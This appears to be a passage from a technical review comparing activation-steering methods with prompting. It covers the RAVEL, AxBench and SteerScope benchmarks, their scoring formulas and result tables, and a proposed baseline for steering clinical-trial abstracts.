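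Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, measured target and off-target change together. They took Llama 2 7B's hidden state for "Paris", found the part that seemed to represent its continent, and replaced it with the same part from "Tokyo". The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". They called the success rate on such prompts Cause. The model should still say that people in Paris speak French, and they called the success rate on those prompts Iso, for isolation. The final score is the average:

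Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

They did this for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations, and tested each method on names or prompts left out of its training. Gender was one of the laureates' attributes. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

| Method | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
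| Directions from an adversarially trained classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Directions trained to cause the change | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions trained to cause the change and leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores make the methods look better than they are. A method that did nothing would have a Cause of about 0% and an Iso of about 100%, because the test focuses on facts the model already gets right. Its final score would be about 50%, which is higher than the scores of three of the five methods on new names. It is therefore better to report target and off-target change as separate numbers.

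In the last two rows, training a direction to leave other attributes unchanged improved the score by 3.6 and 8.3 points. None of the sex and age vectors for trials or biographies was trained this way.

Some attributes remained hard to separate, including a city's country and its language. But if Paris were in Japan, its people might well speak Japanese. *RAVEL* counts that change in language as an error because its scoring has no equivalent of the checklist's middle row. The same problem would arise when testing a sex vector on a rule about pregnancy.

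### Steering against prompting

The obvious rival to steering is to ask for the change in words. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues compared the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. Another model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

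3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so an answer that strongly expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. A steering method that changes nothing also scores zero.

The table also shows how well each method detected the concept, measured as the chance that it ranked a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering score (0 to 2) |
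|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin. The mean difference and the classifier were equally good at detection, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well as the classifier, though both steering scores were poor. This result extends Sadeghi and Becker's finding from two concepts to hundreds.

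*AxBench* is less useful for detecting off-target change because its relevance rating measures only whether the answer is on topic, so an abstract about the wrong antibiotic could get full marks. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises *AxBench* because its concepts are often too fine-grained and its instructions are a random sample not designed to test those concepts.

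Some steering methods have since outperformed prompting on this benchmark. HyperSteer (2025), which uses a separate network to produce the vector, narrowly beat it, scoring 0.742 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.091 against 1.075 on the larger one. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt changes a model's hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They trained vectors to imitate the prompt's effect, with a separate strength for each token. Applied at every layer, their method set a new record of 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

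Combining prompting with steering can also work better than either alone. When Heyman and Vandeputte tested format instructions on the larger model, prompting alone succeeded 85.7% of the time, their best steering method alone 71.9%, and one combination of the two 93.1%.

Yang and colleagues' October 2026 study gives the broadest comparison so far. Their test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods and measures eleven side effects, including lost knowledge, worse mathematics and social bias, each against the same model at strength zero. These are some of the results for the smaller Gemma model in English, on scales from 0 to 2:

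| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Any method of steering hidden states that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. This held in over 99.8% of a million random weightings of the side effects, and in about 90% when most of the weight fell on a few of them.

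Learned steering can now have a stronger effect than a prompt, but a prompt still does less damage. The mean difference, the simplest method and the one closest to most of the sex and age vectors, had a weaker effect than prompting and did more damage. All these tests used small models from 2024. Prompting worked much better with the larger Gemma model in *AxBench*, so its advantage may grow with stronger models.

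For trial abstracts, the baseline is GPT-4o with the same instruction it received when it rewrote the training examples. GPT-4o would probably beat ctELM easily, but mostly because it can copy the drug and the number of patients from the original abstract, while ctELM receives only an embedding.

It is fairer to give GPT-4o the unsteered abstract that ctELM wrote and ask it to change the men to women. Both methods then start with the decoder's 20 wrong drugs. If the rewrites still have 20 and the steered abstracts have 26, steering has done more damage than a one-sentence instruction. This comparison also works for an embedding with no original text, such as the average of two trials, because ctELM can decode it and GPT-4o can edit the result.
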